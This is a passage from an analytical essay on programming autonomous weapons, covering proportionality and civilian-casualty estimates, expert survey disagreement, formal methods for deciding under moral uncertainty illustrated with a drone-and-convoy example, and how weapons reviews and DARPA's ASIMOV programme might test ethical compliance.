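One solution is to measure the advantage in lives too. The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer recommends this in a comment published with *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019). Suppose the convoy's shells would kill ten people in the town, and the strike has a 90% chance of stopping them. The strike would save nine lives on average and kill the two people in the taxi. This estimate is possible because the shells are meant for a known town tonight. Nobody could produce a similar figure for a strike on a headquarters.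 An army would also have to decide whether a foreign civilian's life counts as much as its own soldier's, a question on which Kasher and Yadlin disagreed with Walzer.

Kremnitzer also suggests a test that needs no unit, which is to ask how many of our own civilians the enemy could kill for a similar advantage before we called it unjustified. This is a good check on bias, but it would not persuade a follower of McMahan, who thinks an unjust enemy has no worthwhile advantage to weigh.

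### Estimates and casualty limits

Armies put numbers on one side of the proportionality comparison, the expected harm to civilians. Under the US military's method for estimating collateral damage, planners check whether they have identified the target, whether civilians or protected buildings are within the weapon's range of effects, and whether another weapon or angle would spare them. If some danger remains, they estimate casualties from the area affected, the number of people usually there at that hour and the share of them the weapon would hit. For example, if a blast covers 200 square metres of a workshop that holds five people per 100 square metres by day, ten people are in danger. If half of them would be casualties, the estimate is five. At night, with one person per 100 square metres, the estimate is one.

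Software can do this arithmetic easily, but the result depends on what planners know. The American method leaves out people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as those in passing cars, so it would not count anyone in the taxi. A commander also still has to decide whether five deaths are excessive.

Some armies have set limits on civilian casualties. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. In December 2024 the newspaper reported that Israel had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

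These limits determine only who may approve a strike. A strike that kills 15 people to destroy one truck could be within an officer's authority and still be disproportionate and therefore unlawful. An autonomous weapon without a communications link cannot refer a strike to a superior, so its limit would have to be an absolute ceiling, with lower ceilings for less important targets, as in the governor's table.

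Courts avoid setting numbers by asking what a reasonable person would have decided in the attacker's position. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh civilian lives against military advantage in the same way, and proposed the "reasonable military commander" as the standard. Under this standard, a commander cannot justify deaths just by saying that he found them acceptable. But two reasonable commanders can still decide the same case differently. To program a weapon to follow the standard, an engineer would have to find out what reasonable commanders decide.

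### What the experts answered

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

Each participant read about a country defending itself against an unjust invasion and considered two targets near densely populated areas. One was the invader's military headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, and the other was a fairly small air base, one of three. The opportunity to attack would probably be gone the next day, and there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who accepted a target as legitimate could then allow an attack only if it killed no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it killed, set a maximum number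 of civilian deaths, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

The table shows the answers of those who named a number. Half of each group's answers fell within the range given.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
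| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would stop at 50 deaths or fewer, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. Statman and colleagues set a lenient test of agreement, in which the middle half of a group's answers should span a range no wider than the median answer. They split the experts by nationality, and every group failed. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, while American officers did worst, with a range 5.43 times the median for the same target.

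The experts did understand the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. Academics from different fields gave similar answers, and combat experience made little difference to how officers answered, but Israeli officers accepted fewer deaths than American ones. The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the order of the targets and whether the text mentioned an estimate of 30 deaths. They conclude that these details influenced academics and the public but not officers. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the effects is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

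The disagreement is harder to dismiss, though only 66 academics and 99 officers gave a number for the headquarters. Kremnitzer attributes it partly to the vagueness of the rule, partly to conflicting moral intuitions, and partly to different guesses about how much the attack would achieve. Better intelligence could bring those guesses closer together, but the experiment cannot show how much of the disagreement they explain.

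Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar, replies in the same report that the experiment tests the wrong thing. He thinks proportionality protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He notes that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attackers had neglected precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. His view is useful to designers, because they can check whether a drone checked its target a second time. But a drone could take every precaution and still kill hundreds of people for a minor gain, so it would also need a limit on civilian harm.

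No one appears to have repeated the experiment with experts. An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 legal experts about targeted killings and found that their judgements responded to relevant facts. The closest later work is *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (2025), by Julia Elad-Strenger, Statman and Thomas Kessler, which surveyed the public in Israel and the United States in six studies. Most of these studies used a similar attack on a headquarters, according to *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026). People on the right consistently accepted more civilian deaths than people on the left, even when the countries were fictional and participants imagined themselves as neutral observers. In the last study, the researchers told participants either that their own political group largely accepted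 civilian deaths or that it strongly opposed them. This changed what participants believed about their group but not how many deaths they would accept.

### Training a machine on the answers

If an army still trained a model to copy the experts, the model would have to turn many answers to the same case into one, and the result would depend on how the engineers measured error. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the mean answer, while one trained to minimise absolute error learns the median. For the headquarters, the academics' median was 125 deaths, but their mean was 2,027 because a few people gave enormous numbers. The officers' median was 50 and their mean was 11,448. The routine choice of an error measure could therefore multiply the permitted deaths by about 16 if the model copied the academics, or by about 229 if it copied the officers.

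A competent team would notice a limit of 11,448 and remove the extreme answers, but that too is a moral decision, because some respondents may have meant them. The team would also have to choose which experts the model should copy. A model trained on American officers' answers would permit more deaths than one trained on Israeli officers' answers. The model might look more reliable than the experts because it gave the same answer every time, but this consistency would only hide their disagreement. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, argues that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on whether experts can guide real decisions at all. The same doubt would apply to a model that reproduced their judgments perfectly.

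A more cautious designer could use the disagreement by letting the weapon strike only if at least three-quarters of the experts would accept the expected harm. Among the academics who named a number, that would set the limit at 50 deaths for the headquarters and 15 for the air base. The designer would still have to decide how to count those who chose zero deaths or almost any number of deaths.

An article on the legal site Just Security argues that human commanders should be similarly cautious and hold fire in borderline cases, partly because they may overrate their own military advantage and undervalue civilians who support the enemy. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan see the appeal of this but warn that holding fire can leave other civilians exposed to attack. They suggest that states might make an exception in a war for national survival.

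## How could a machine decide when it is unsure which moral theory is right?

A designer who programs a weapon to hold fire in borderline cases has adopted a crude rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Philosophers have proposed more exact rules, and programmers have tried several of them on trolley problems, a library computer and an imaginary firefighting robot. None of these tests involved a weapon, so applying the methods to the drone above the convoy is an extrapolation.

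### The convoy in numbers

In the version of the convoy case where the facts are known, a strike now would stop the shells meant for the town but kill the two civilians in the taxi. The drone could instead wait for the taxi to pass, at some risk of losing the convoy, or abort and let the convoy through. Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.55 in consequentialism, 0.30 in just war theory and 0.15 in a strict rights view, on which it is hardly ever permissible to kill an innocent person, even as a side effect. On each view, every option has a *choiceworthiness*, a number for the strength of the reasons to choose it. The credences and choiceworthiness values here are invented.

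| Option | Consequentialism (0.55) | Just war theory (0.30) | Strict rights view (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 10 | 2 | −40 |
| Wait for the taxi to pass | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Abort | 0 | 3 | 4 |

A consequentialist who accepted these figures would strike at once, because the convoy might escape and shell the town. A just war theorist would wait, because double intention requires it. Someone who held the strict rights view would also wait, because they would consider striking now a terrible wrong.

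All three views put waiting above aborting, so the drone should not abort while it can still wait, whatever the credences are. Żuradzki (2016), in *Meta-Reasoning in Making Moral Decisions under Normative Uncertainty*, defends a similar principle: an agent should choose one act over another if some theories give a reason to prefer it and none gives a reason to prefer the other. If a weapon had two equally good aim points and only one endangered a shepherd's goats, it could use this principle to choose the other. Most theories may give no reason to spare the goats, but none favours killing them. The principle cannot help with the choice between striking and waiting, because the three views conflict on it.

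### Follow one theory, or average them all

The simplest method is to act on the theory with the highest credence and ignore the rest. In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it called My Favourite Theory, under which a conscientious person chooses an option "permitted by the most credible moral theory". The designer finds consequentialism most credible, so the drone strikes and the people in the taxi die, even though she thinks it 45% likely that the drone should have waited.

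Żuradzki gives a counterexample to My Favourite Theory, adapted from Gustafsson and Torpman's own paper. You have a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which act A is slightly wrong and act B is merely acceptable, and 0.4 in one on which A is saintly and B is terrible. If you follow My Favourite Theory, you choose B, which avoids a minor wrong but carries a 40% risk of being terrible.

The method also depends on how you count theories. Suppose the designer notices that her consequentialism is two views, with credences of 0.28 and 0.27. Just war theory, at 0.30, is now her favourite, so the drone waits. She has changed only the labels on her beliefs, and that should not decide whether two people live. In its favour, the method never requires anyone to compare the values of one theory with those of another, which is very hard.

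The best-known alternative is to treat doubt about morality like doubt about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that, when the values of different theories are comparable, people should maximise *expected choiceworthiness*, the average value of an option over all the theories, each weighted by its credence:

EC(a) = C₁ × V₁(a) + C₂ × V₂(a) + C₃ × V₃(a) + …

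Here C is the credence in a theory and V(a) is the value of option *a* on that theory. For the convoy:

- Strike now: (0.55 × 10) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.15 × −40) = 0.1
- Wait: (0.55 × 6) + (0.30 × 8) + (0.15 × 5) = 6.45
- Abort: (0.55 × 0) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) = 1.5

The drone waits. Waiting is only second best on the view the designer thinks most likely, but it is good on every view. The result is also robust, because averaging would favour an immediate strike only if striking scored above 2.3 on the strict rights view, which would mean mild approval.

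### Voting and bargaining

Some moral theories do not supply numbers like these. A list of duties may tell you that lying is worse than being rude without telling you how much worse. Voting methods need only a ranking from each theory. In a vote by first choices, weighted by credence, striking wins with 0.55. The *Borda count* uses the whole ranking, and gives each option a score on each theory:

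B(a) = (number of options ranked below *a*) − (number of options ranked above *a*)

With three options, a theory's top choice scores 2, its middle choice 0 and its bottom choice −2. When these scores are weighted by credence and added up, waiting gets 0.9, striking 0.2 and aborting −1.1, so the drone waits, as it does under averaging.

Kyle Bogosian recommended a mixture of the two methods for machines in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017). He thought it would let engineers, officials and philosophers who disagree work on the same machine. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, set out his procedure in four steps:

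1. Average the theories whose values are comparable, and treat the result as one theory.
2. Give Borda scores to the options on each theory that only ranks them.
3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, so that no theory counts for more just because its numbers are bigger.
4. Multiply by the credences and add up.

Another proposal is a *moral parliament*, which Nick Bostrom sketched in 2009 and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed in 2021. Each theory gets seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to your credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. With 55 of the 100 seats, the consequentialists would have no reason to bargain under plain majority rule. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of adoption equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually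 wins.

In the convoy case, the consequentialists would lose only 4 points by waiting. They might agree to wait if the other delegates supported something the consequentialists cared about more, such as an attack on an ammunition depot next week. Such a compromise is attractive but hard to program, because the same delegates could reach many different bargains and someone has to specify how they negotiate. The delegates also have little to trade when the drone is on a single mission.

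### Refusing what may be gravely wrong

A hunter who cannot tell whether something moving in the trees is a deer or a person should not shoot. Żuradzki describes how some writers extend this to moral doubt, arguing that one should not do something that might be monstrous. A machine could follow a similar rule by rejecting any option that scores −30 or lower under a theory with a credence of at least 0.10, then averaging over the options that remain. This rule excludes the immediate strike, and the drone waits.

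This rule works best when avoiding the act means losing little. Żuradzki points out that someone who gives up meat in case eating it is wrong loses only a little pleasure or health, but that other cases involve important values on both sides. Here, aborting would leave the people of the town exposed to the shelling, so a consequentialist might value it at −50 rather than 0. The rule would then forbid both striking and aborting, and if waiting became impossible, the drone would have no permitted option.

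### If the drone cannot wait

Suppose the convoy is about to enter a tunnel, so the drone must strike now or let it go. With the original numbers, the methods give these answers:

| Method | Waiting is possible | Waiting is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Strike | Strike |
| Vote by first choices | Strike | Strike |
| Borda count | Wait | Strike |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Wait | Abort |
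| Refusal of grave wrongs | Wait | Abort |

The Borda count's recommendation switches because, with two options, the method is just a majority vote. It doesn't take into account that a just war theorist would only slightly prefer aborting (3 against 2), while someone with the strict rights view would consider the strike far worse than aborting (4 against −40). Averaging does take this into account, and the drone aborts.

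But averaging now depends on a number that nobody can check. If the strike's value under the strict rights view is −20 instead of −40, its average rises from 0.1 to 3.1. That is more than the 1.5 for aborting, so the drone kills the two people in the taxi. The drone's choice changes at about −31. No experiment could show whether the true value is above or below that, or whether there is a true value.

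### No common scale

Żuradzki uses a checkpoint to explain why moral uncertainty is worse than ordinary uncertainty. A car approaches despite signs and warnings, and the people inside may be civilians or attackers. On one common view, the soldiers may act despite more doubt if 20 of them are in danger than if only 5 are. That comparison is hard, but it weighs lives against lives, whereas consequentialism and a theory of rights share no common unit. Some philosophers conclude that calling a wrong on one theory worse than a wrong on another is meaningless, and that tables like the one for the convoy are therefore meaningless too.

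One reply is Bogosian's third step, which rescales each theory's values so that they have the same spread. If the spread is calculated from the drone's three options above the convoy, waiting scores 0.62, striking 0.15 and aborting −0.76, and it hardly matters whether the strict rights view valued the strike at −40 or −20. This solves the problem when the drone can wait. But when it has only two options, every theory's scores become +1 for one and −1 for the other, however far apart its original values were, so the drone strikes by 55 to 45, as in a majority vote.

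Rescaling also makes the decision depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the drone's software lists a third option, bombing the hospital, which scores −100 on all three views. On the consequentialist view, the difference between striking and aborting is now small compared with how bad it would be to bomb the hospital. On the strict rights view, the strike already scored very low, so the difference between striking and aborting remains large. The rescaled scores now favour aborting. If a programmer deleted the hospital option, which every view rejects, the drone could strike and kill the people in the taxi.

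Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, found the same flaw in software and explain why it is hard to remove. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a non-random voting system that always respects unanimous preferences and is unaffected by irrelevant options must be a dictatorship. A designer therefore has to give up one of these properties. A weapon could delete forbidden options before the vote, much as Arkin's governor checks prohibitions first. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would solve the more complicated cases.

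They average the spread over all the situations that the machine will meet, instead of measuring it over the options in a single decision. Bogosian also wanted to use a representative set of actions, but Takeshita and colleagues found such a set too hard to choose and used only the options at hand. For a weapon, averaging would make the choice of reference missions a moral decision, and an army that preferred a different answer could pick different missions. If most of the missions took place over empty desert, where someone with the strict rights view would have little to object to, that view's average spread would be small and its objection to the strike would carry much more weight.

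Researchers might also find a common scale by asking people. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that experts could state the values directly, or say what a machine should do in various cases so that researchers could infer the scale from their answers. But the experts whom Statman and his colleagues surveyed could not agree even about the case of one headquarters, and comparing whole moral theories is a less familiar task.

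### A tiny credence in an extreme view

Averaging has a second problem, *fanaticism*, in which a theory you hardly believe determines what you do because the stakes under it are so high. Suppose the designer's credence in the strict rights view is only 0.001, but the strike's value under that view is −10,000. If the other two views share the remaining credence in the same proportions as before, the strike averages about −2.8 and aborting about 1.1, so the drone lets the convoy go because of the rights view.

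Fanaticism can also favour killing. In the original case, the drone could wait, and averaging favoured waiting. Suppose we add a credence of 0.001 in a militant creed on which destroying the enemy at once is a sacred duty worth 10,000 points. The score for an immediate strike rises to about 10.1 while the score for waiting stays at about 6.4, so the drone no longer waits for the taxi to pass.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) gave the problem its first formal definition in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to save people in only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room. The left room has four residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian would choose the left room, which saves two people on average. The robot's version of deontology includes an overriding duty to save the person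 who is visibly dying.

| | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against a theory in which it has 99% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that a theory with high enough stakes will determine the average, however small the robot's credence in it. They prove the same of *maximin*, the rule of ignoring credences and choosing the option whose worst value on any theory is highest.

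One replacement, the *trimmed mean*, leaves out the theories on which an option has the highest and lowest value, up to a set share of credence at each end. If the robot trims 10%, it ignores deontology and goes left. Another, the *highest median*, picks the option with the highest median value, weighting each theory by its credence. This rule is provably never fanatical, but a theory with a credence above 0.5 always determines the choice, even if the act is terrible according to every other theory.

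The convoy case shows how serious that drawback can be. Consequentialism has more than half the credence (0.55), so it sets the middle values at 10 for striking, 6 for waiting and 0 for aborting, and the drone strikes even when it can wait. With the trimmed mean, the result depends on how much the designer trims. If she trims 10%, the strict rights view still counts and the drone waits. If she trims 20%, that view is excluded wherever its values are the highest or lowest, and the drone strikes because striking scores 6.1 and waiting 5.7. Szabo and colleagues favour a moderate amount of trimming but leave open what counts as a low credence.

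No formula can distinguish a fanatic's extreme value from that of someone who has noticed an atrocity. For a weapon, it might be better to let a small credence help block a strike but never help trigger one. This rule would exclude the militant creed but keep the warning about the taxi. It resembles the case for minimally just AI as a hedge and has the same weakness, since a drone that holds fire may leave the town to be shelled.

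### What programmers have built

Bogosian described a procedure but wrote no program. Ecoffet and Lehman used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train software agents on simple grid versions of the trolley problem. They compared two ways of combining utilitarianism with a deontological theory.

In *Nash voting*, a separate agent represents each theory. Every agent gets the same number of votes to cast for or against actions, and the program multiplies each agent's votes by the credence in its theory. Of the systems in this group of studies, this is the closest to a moral parliament. It did badly in the basic trolley problem, where the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. The agents had no reason to save votes, so each used all of them on its first choice. When they faced two trolley problems in a row, without knowing how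 serious the second would be, they sometimes held votes back, and the number of people began to affect the result.

The researchers then added a middle option, diverting the trolley towards two people, which was tolerable under both theories. Pushing a large man in front of the trolley was best under the utilitarian theory, and doing nothing was best under the deontological one. Apart from a few glitches, Nash voting never chose the compromise. *Variance voting*, which rescales the theories by their typical spread, chose it whenever the credences in the two theories were fairly close. Waiting is a similar compromise for the drone above the convoy, so Nash voting looks like a poor choice for a drone with one decision to make.

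Takeshita and colleagues used language models to supply the values. They trained one model each on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based examples, gave the three equal credence because philosophers support the theories in roughly equal numbers, and combined the outputs with Bogosian's method. They report that the results matched common-sense morality to some extent and were at least as appropriate as those of existing systems. But they admit that the training data was flawed, because online workers had rated how pleasant a situation was for one person, whereas a utilitarian counts everyone affected. A drone using such a model might score the strike without counting the people in the taxi, and a sound method of averaging would not correct that error.

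Another approach avoids averaging. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) programmed a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which asks whether you could still defend your choice after seeing how it turned out. Suppose you can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. You could defend tossing the coin even if you lost, because the odds were good, but you couldn't defend taking the apple, because you gave up a good chance of something much better. The program counts an action's outcome as indefensible if it breaks a principle that an outcome of another action does not, and if the first action was also more likely to break that principle. It then chooses the action most likely to have a defensible outcome.

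The researchers tested the program on an imaginary university library. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the program can use other students' records to identify a book that would help. Recommending the book raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%. When passing was all that counted, the program recommended the book. When the researchers added a rule against misusing personal data, every outcome of recommending it became indefensible, because each one broke the rule. Not recommending it remained defensible in the 30% of cases where the student passed anyway, so the program made no recommendation.

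A drone using this method could wait and lose the convoy without having made a mistake, if the odds of catching it later had been good. The method would also leave a record of reasons that an investigator could read. Kolker and colleagues say the method could work as a module like Arkin's governor, but they did not build one. They had to list the possible outcomes by hand, and they warn that combining incompatible theories can produce "worst of both worlds" solutions.

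*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to sequences of decisions and let people rank theories instead of giving them credences. Its test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Without it, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute period, while Carla would have a 10% chance if he took hers. The program had Hal steal the insulin when his welfare and Carla's ranked equally, but stay at home when hers ranked first, because then no risk to her was allowed, however small. Ranking one theory above another is fanatical by design, because the lower-ranked theory matters only when the higher-ranked one rates the options equally.

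The planner solved each version of the problem in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The researchers expect the computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the method only for small problems. Planning for a drone that follows a moving convoy past a hospital, with civilians walking in and out of range, would involve far more combinations.

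*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) uses the firefighting robot again to argue that credences should change with the situation. The robot must choose between saving a patient and saving a hospital's insulin during a blockade. It starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, but has no time to predict properly how long the blockade will last. It therefore cuts that credence to 0.2 for the option of saving the insulin, and saves the patient. The idea would be useful for a weapon, because forecasts of military advantage are often bad too.

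Szabo and Modgil prove that, under this method, the machine may choose one option even when every theory favours the other. In their example, two forms of utilitarianism both favour saving the insulin over the patient, by 1 to 0 and by 4 to 3, but because the robot weights the theories differently for each room, the weighted averages are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient. They defend this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. The defence is unconvincing because a bad forecast is a reason to doubt the forecast, not the moral theory that uses it. The robot could have lowered the expected benefit of saving the insulin without changing its credences in the theories. A designer who confuses factual and moral uncertainty in this way could build a drone that strikes when every theory favours waiting.

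Much of the latest work uses large language models. *MoralReason* (2025) describes training them to apply a named theory, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, to new situations, using 680 ambiguous scenarios. Models trained this way could supply the separate verdicts needed for averaging or voting. But *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which describes having a model argue dilemmas from an assigned ethical framework and judge its own arguments, concludes that such training can make a model's decisions more consistent without making them better.

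*MET* (2026) goes further and has the model choose a method for each situation from several offered in the prompt, including reasoning within one theory, picking the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and maximin. With the convoy's original numbers, picking the most probable answer means striking, while maximising expected value and maximin both mean waiting. A weapon that chose its method afresh each time could therefore justify striking or waiting, and nobody could predict from its principles what it would do. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note in *Dropouts in Confidence* that language models tend to be too sure of their answers, so a model is also a doubtful source for the credences.

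### Whose doubt is it?

All these methods need credences, and researchers disagree about what a credence is. MacAskill and his co-authors treat it as one person's degree of belief in a moral theory. Szabo and colleagues define it as the extent to which a society supports the theory. Ecoffet and Lehman would accept either the designer's beliefs or a survey of the people with a stake in the decision.

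The formulas work equally well with all of these, so the difference is easy to miss. The 0.55 in the convoy example could mean that one designer is 55% confident in consequentialism. It could also mean that 55 officers out of 100 are certain of consequentialism, 30 are certain of just war theory and 15 are certain of the strict rights view. In the second case nobody is uncertain, and the formulas would be settling a disagreement among the officers rather than handling anyone's doubt.

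The two cases call for different justifications. A designer who averages protects herself against her own mistakes, and she has good reason to do so even if nobody else shares her credences. The 15 officers have no such reason to accept the average. They think the strike is an atrocity, and disagreement from 55 colleagues does not commit them to a compromise. To persuade them, someone would have to show that the procedure was fair, which includes explaining why the officers had a say and the people in the taxi did not.

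The case against fanaticism also depends on who holds the credence. Szabo and colleagues object that fanaticism lets a tiny minority dictate to a society. This objection is strong if credences represent shares of the population, but much weaker if they represent one person's beliefs, because a designer who sees a 1% chance that she is about to authorise a massacre may be right to give that chance heavy weight. Unlike her, groups also have a motive to exaggerate. If the 15 officers knew that the software would average everyone's values, they could report −4,000 instead of −40.

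A survey can still help one person decide. The designer might learn that about a third of philosophers lean towards consequentialism, take that as evidence and lower her credence in it from 0.55 to 0.40. But the 0.40 would reflect her own judgement of how far to trust philosophers. If she copied the survey figures into the software, the drone would act on a degree of belief that perhaps nobody holds. The drone has no moral beliefs of its own, so someone has to adopt the figures as their own beliefs and take responsibility for them.

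## How would anyone know that a weapon keeps to its principles?

Whoever chooses a weapon's principles must also find out whether the weapon follows them. The law already provides for a weapons review, in which a state determines whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Under Additional Protocol I, each state decides how to carry out the review, and no outside body checks the result.

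The procedure works well for artillery shells because reviewers can fire a few hundred, measure how far they land from the aim point, and assume that the next batch will scatter in the same way. It works much less well for a drone with a learned model, because the drone's behaviour depends on what its camera sees and reviewers can't test every scene.

Some weapons might also keep learning after the review. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that such weapons may change in ways their operators can't monitor, and that benchmarks leave gaps because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". An army can prevent learning after the review by freezing the model beforehand. But every update that changes whom the weapon attacks then needs a new review, which is difficult if the army retrains its drones every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage.

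Freezing the model does nothing about unfamiliar scenes. Suppose a weapon completes *n* independent test runs without a wrongful strike. Its true error rate *p* could still be as high as the value that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n

After 300 test runs without an error, reviewers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At a 1% error rate, a fleet that attacked a thousand times would make about ten wrongful strikes. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free runs. Both figures assume that the tests contain the same mix of situations as the war. Testers cannot stage 3,000 realistic attacks beside working hospitals, so they use simulations.

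### DARPA's search for a benchmark

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, is paying contractors to try to develop such tests, but not to build weapons. The programme is called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The name also refers to Isaac Asimov, whose stories describe robots that follow simple ethical laws with disastrous results. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's web page, the aim is to measure the "ethical difficulty" of a mission and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it in line with military values.

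Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the intended ethical scale with Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s for rating how mature a technology is. Engineers rating a radio usually agree on what a working one does, but testers using an ethical scale have to settle what counts as working before they can measure anything.

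In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

DARPA told the teams to start from the US military's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to Space Daily, CoVar planned a "mathematics of ethics" that would use knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) to represent a scenario and the commander's intent, and to rate how hard the scenario is. Saab describes "incremental stressing", which resembles an exam that adapts to the candidate's answers. These approaches differ more in engineering than in moral theory. Lockheed Martin's researchers, however, worked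 with Ronald Arkin on a design explicitly based on named moral theories.

The programme was due to last 24 months, so it should end around December 2026. DARPA's page lists no results. The published work consists of designs and small demonstrations. Some of it comes from contractors' teams that had American defence funding but don't name ASIMOV.

### A number for the law, a letter for morality

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose to test a weapon by building an argument that it acts ethically. The argument is a graph with that claim at the top. Nobody can prove the claim directly, so the team divide it into five claims, one for each of the military's AI principles. They divide those into smaller claims until they reach ones that a simulation can confirm or refute, such as whether the weapon detected a hospital. An inspector who doubted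 the conclusion could trace it down to the evidence.

The weapon then receives an *autonomy readiness level* for each principle. The first part is a whole number for legal compliance, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum set by a military lawyer, and higher numbers mean percentage improvements over that minimum. Arkin and colleagues don't define what the percentages measure, and it is hard to see how one lawful attack could be 20% more lawful than another. Civilian deaths avoided would be a natural measure, but it would partly overlap with what the second part of the score is meant to capture.

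The second part is an optional letter for moral conduct that goes further than the law requires. The team discuss four kinds:

- **Honour.** Some lawful attacks would disgrace the force that made them, so the weapon should find a more honourable way to attack or give up the attack. This comes from virtue ethics. The decision not to bomb the Taliban funeral is a plausible example.
- **Effects after the war.** A lawful strike can create the next generation of enemies, or destroy a power station that civilians will need in peacetime.
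- **The soldier's dilemma.** Sometimes every option is bad, as when a child soldier opens fire. The law allows soldiers to defend themselves, but the weapon should look for another way. The team also include the conscience of someone who fights in a war that he considers unjust.
- **Double intention.** The weapon should meet Walzer's requirement to accept costs in order to spare civilians.

The letters don't quite match this list. In the team's example, A stands for double intention, B for honour, C for assurance about *jus ad bellum* (the justice of going to war) and D for reasoning that helps a soldier with difficult choices. No letter covers the effects after the war. C would be of little use in practice, since governments treat their own causes as just. D applies only if there is a soldier to help, and with an autonomous weapon there may not be one.

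Some of this conduct is much easier to test than the rest. A tester could check for double intention by giving a drone two ways to attack the convoy, one less likely to succeed but safer for the people in the taxi. Arkin's 2009 governor would have failed because it never made such a trade. Effects after the war are far harder to test because a simulated attack ends minutes after the explosion. The simulator can record whether the power station is still standing, but not whether a dead man's sons join the enemy ten years later.

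Keeping the letters separate from the number avoids the need to put different theories on a common scale, which was difficult with the methods for moral uncertainty. Nobody has to decide, for example, how much honour is worth one civilian life. The drawback is that moral failure doesn't lower the readiness level. A weapon that meets the legal minimum and earns no letters still has a readiness level of 1, and a busy official may not check the letters.

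### One mission, many versions

The simulated tests begin with a mission, such as the convoy attack, which Arkin and colleagues reuse. They write a description of the mission with adjustable parts, and software generates many variants from it. One variant might put a family in the taxi, and another might have the taxi drive off after two minutes.

Three assessments then feed into the readiness level. Before the simulation starts, testers fix ratings for the mission's *ethical difficulty* and the weapon's *ethical capability*, the latter based on its design documents and earlier tests. The third assessment, *ethical activity*, covers what the weapon does in each variant, including what it senses, how it interprets the situation and how it decides whether to attack. The team give no formula for combining the three and report no scores for any weapon.

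The variants can expose only the faults that somebody thought to look for. If the taxi never moves, the tests won't show that a drone is unable to wait for it to leave. The results also depend on how each principle is defined. Arkin and colleagues describe proportionality as avoiding "an excessive amount of force", but the law compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage. A tester who relied on their wording could pass a drone for choosing a small missile even if the strike killed far too many people for the value of the target. The military lawyer who sets the baseline should catch this.

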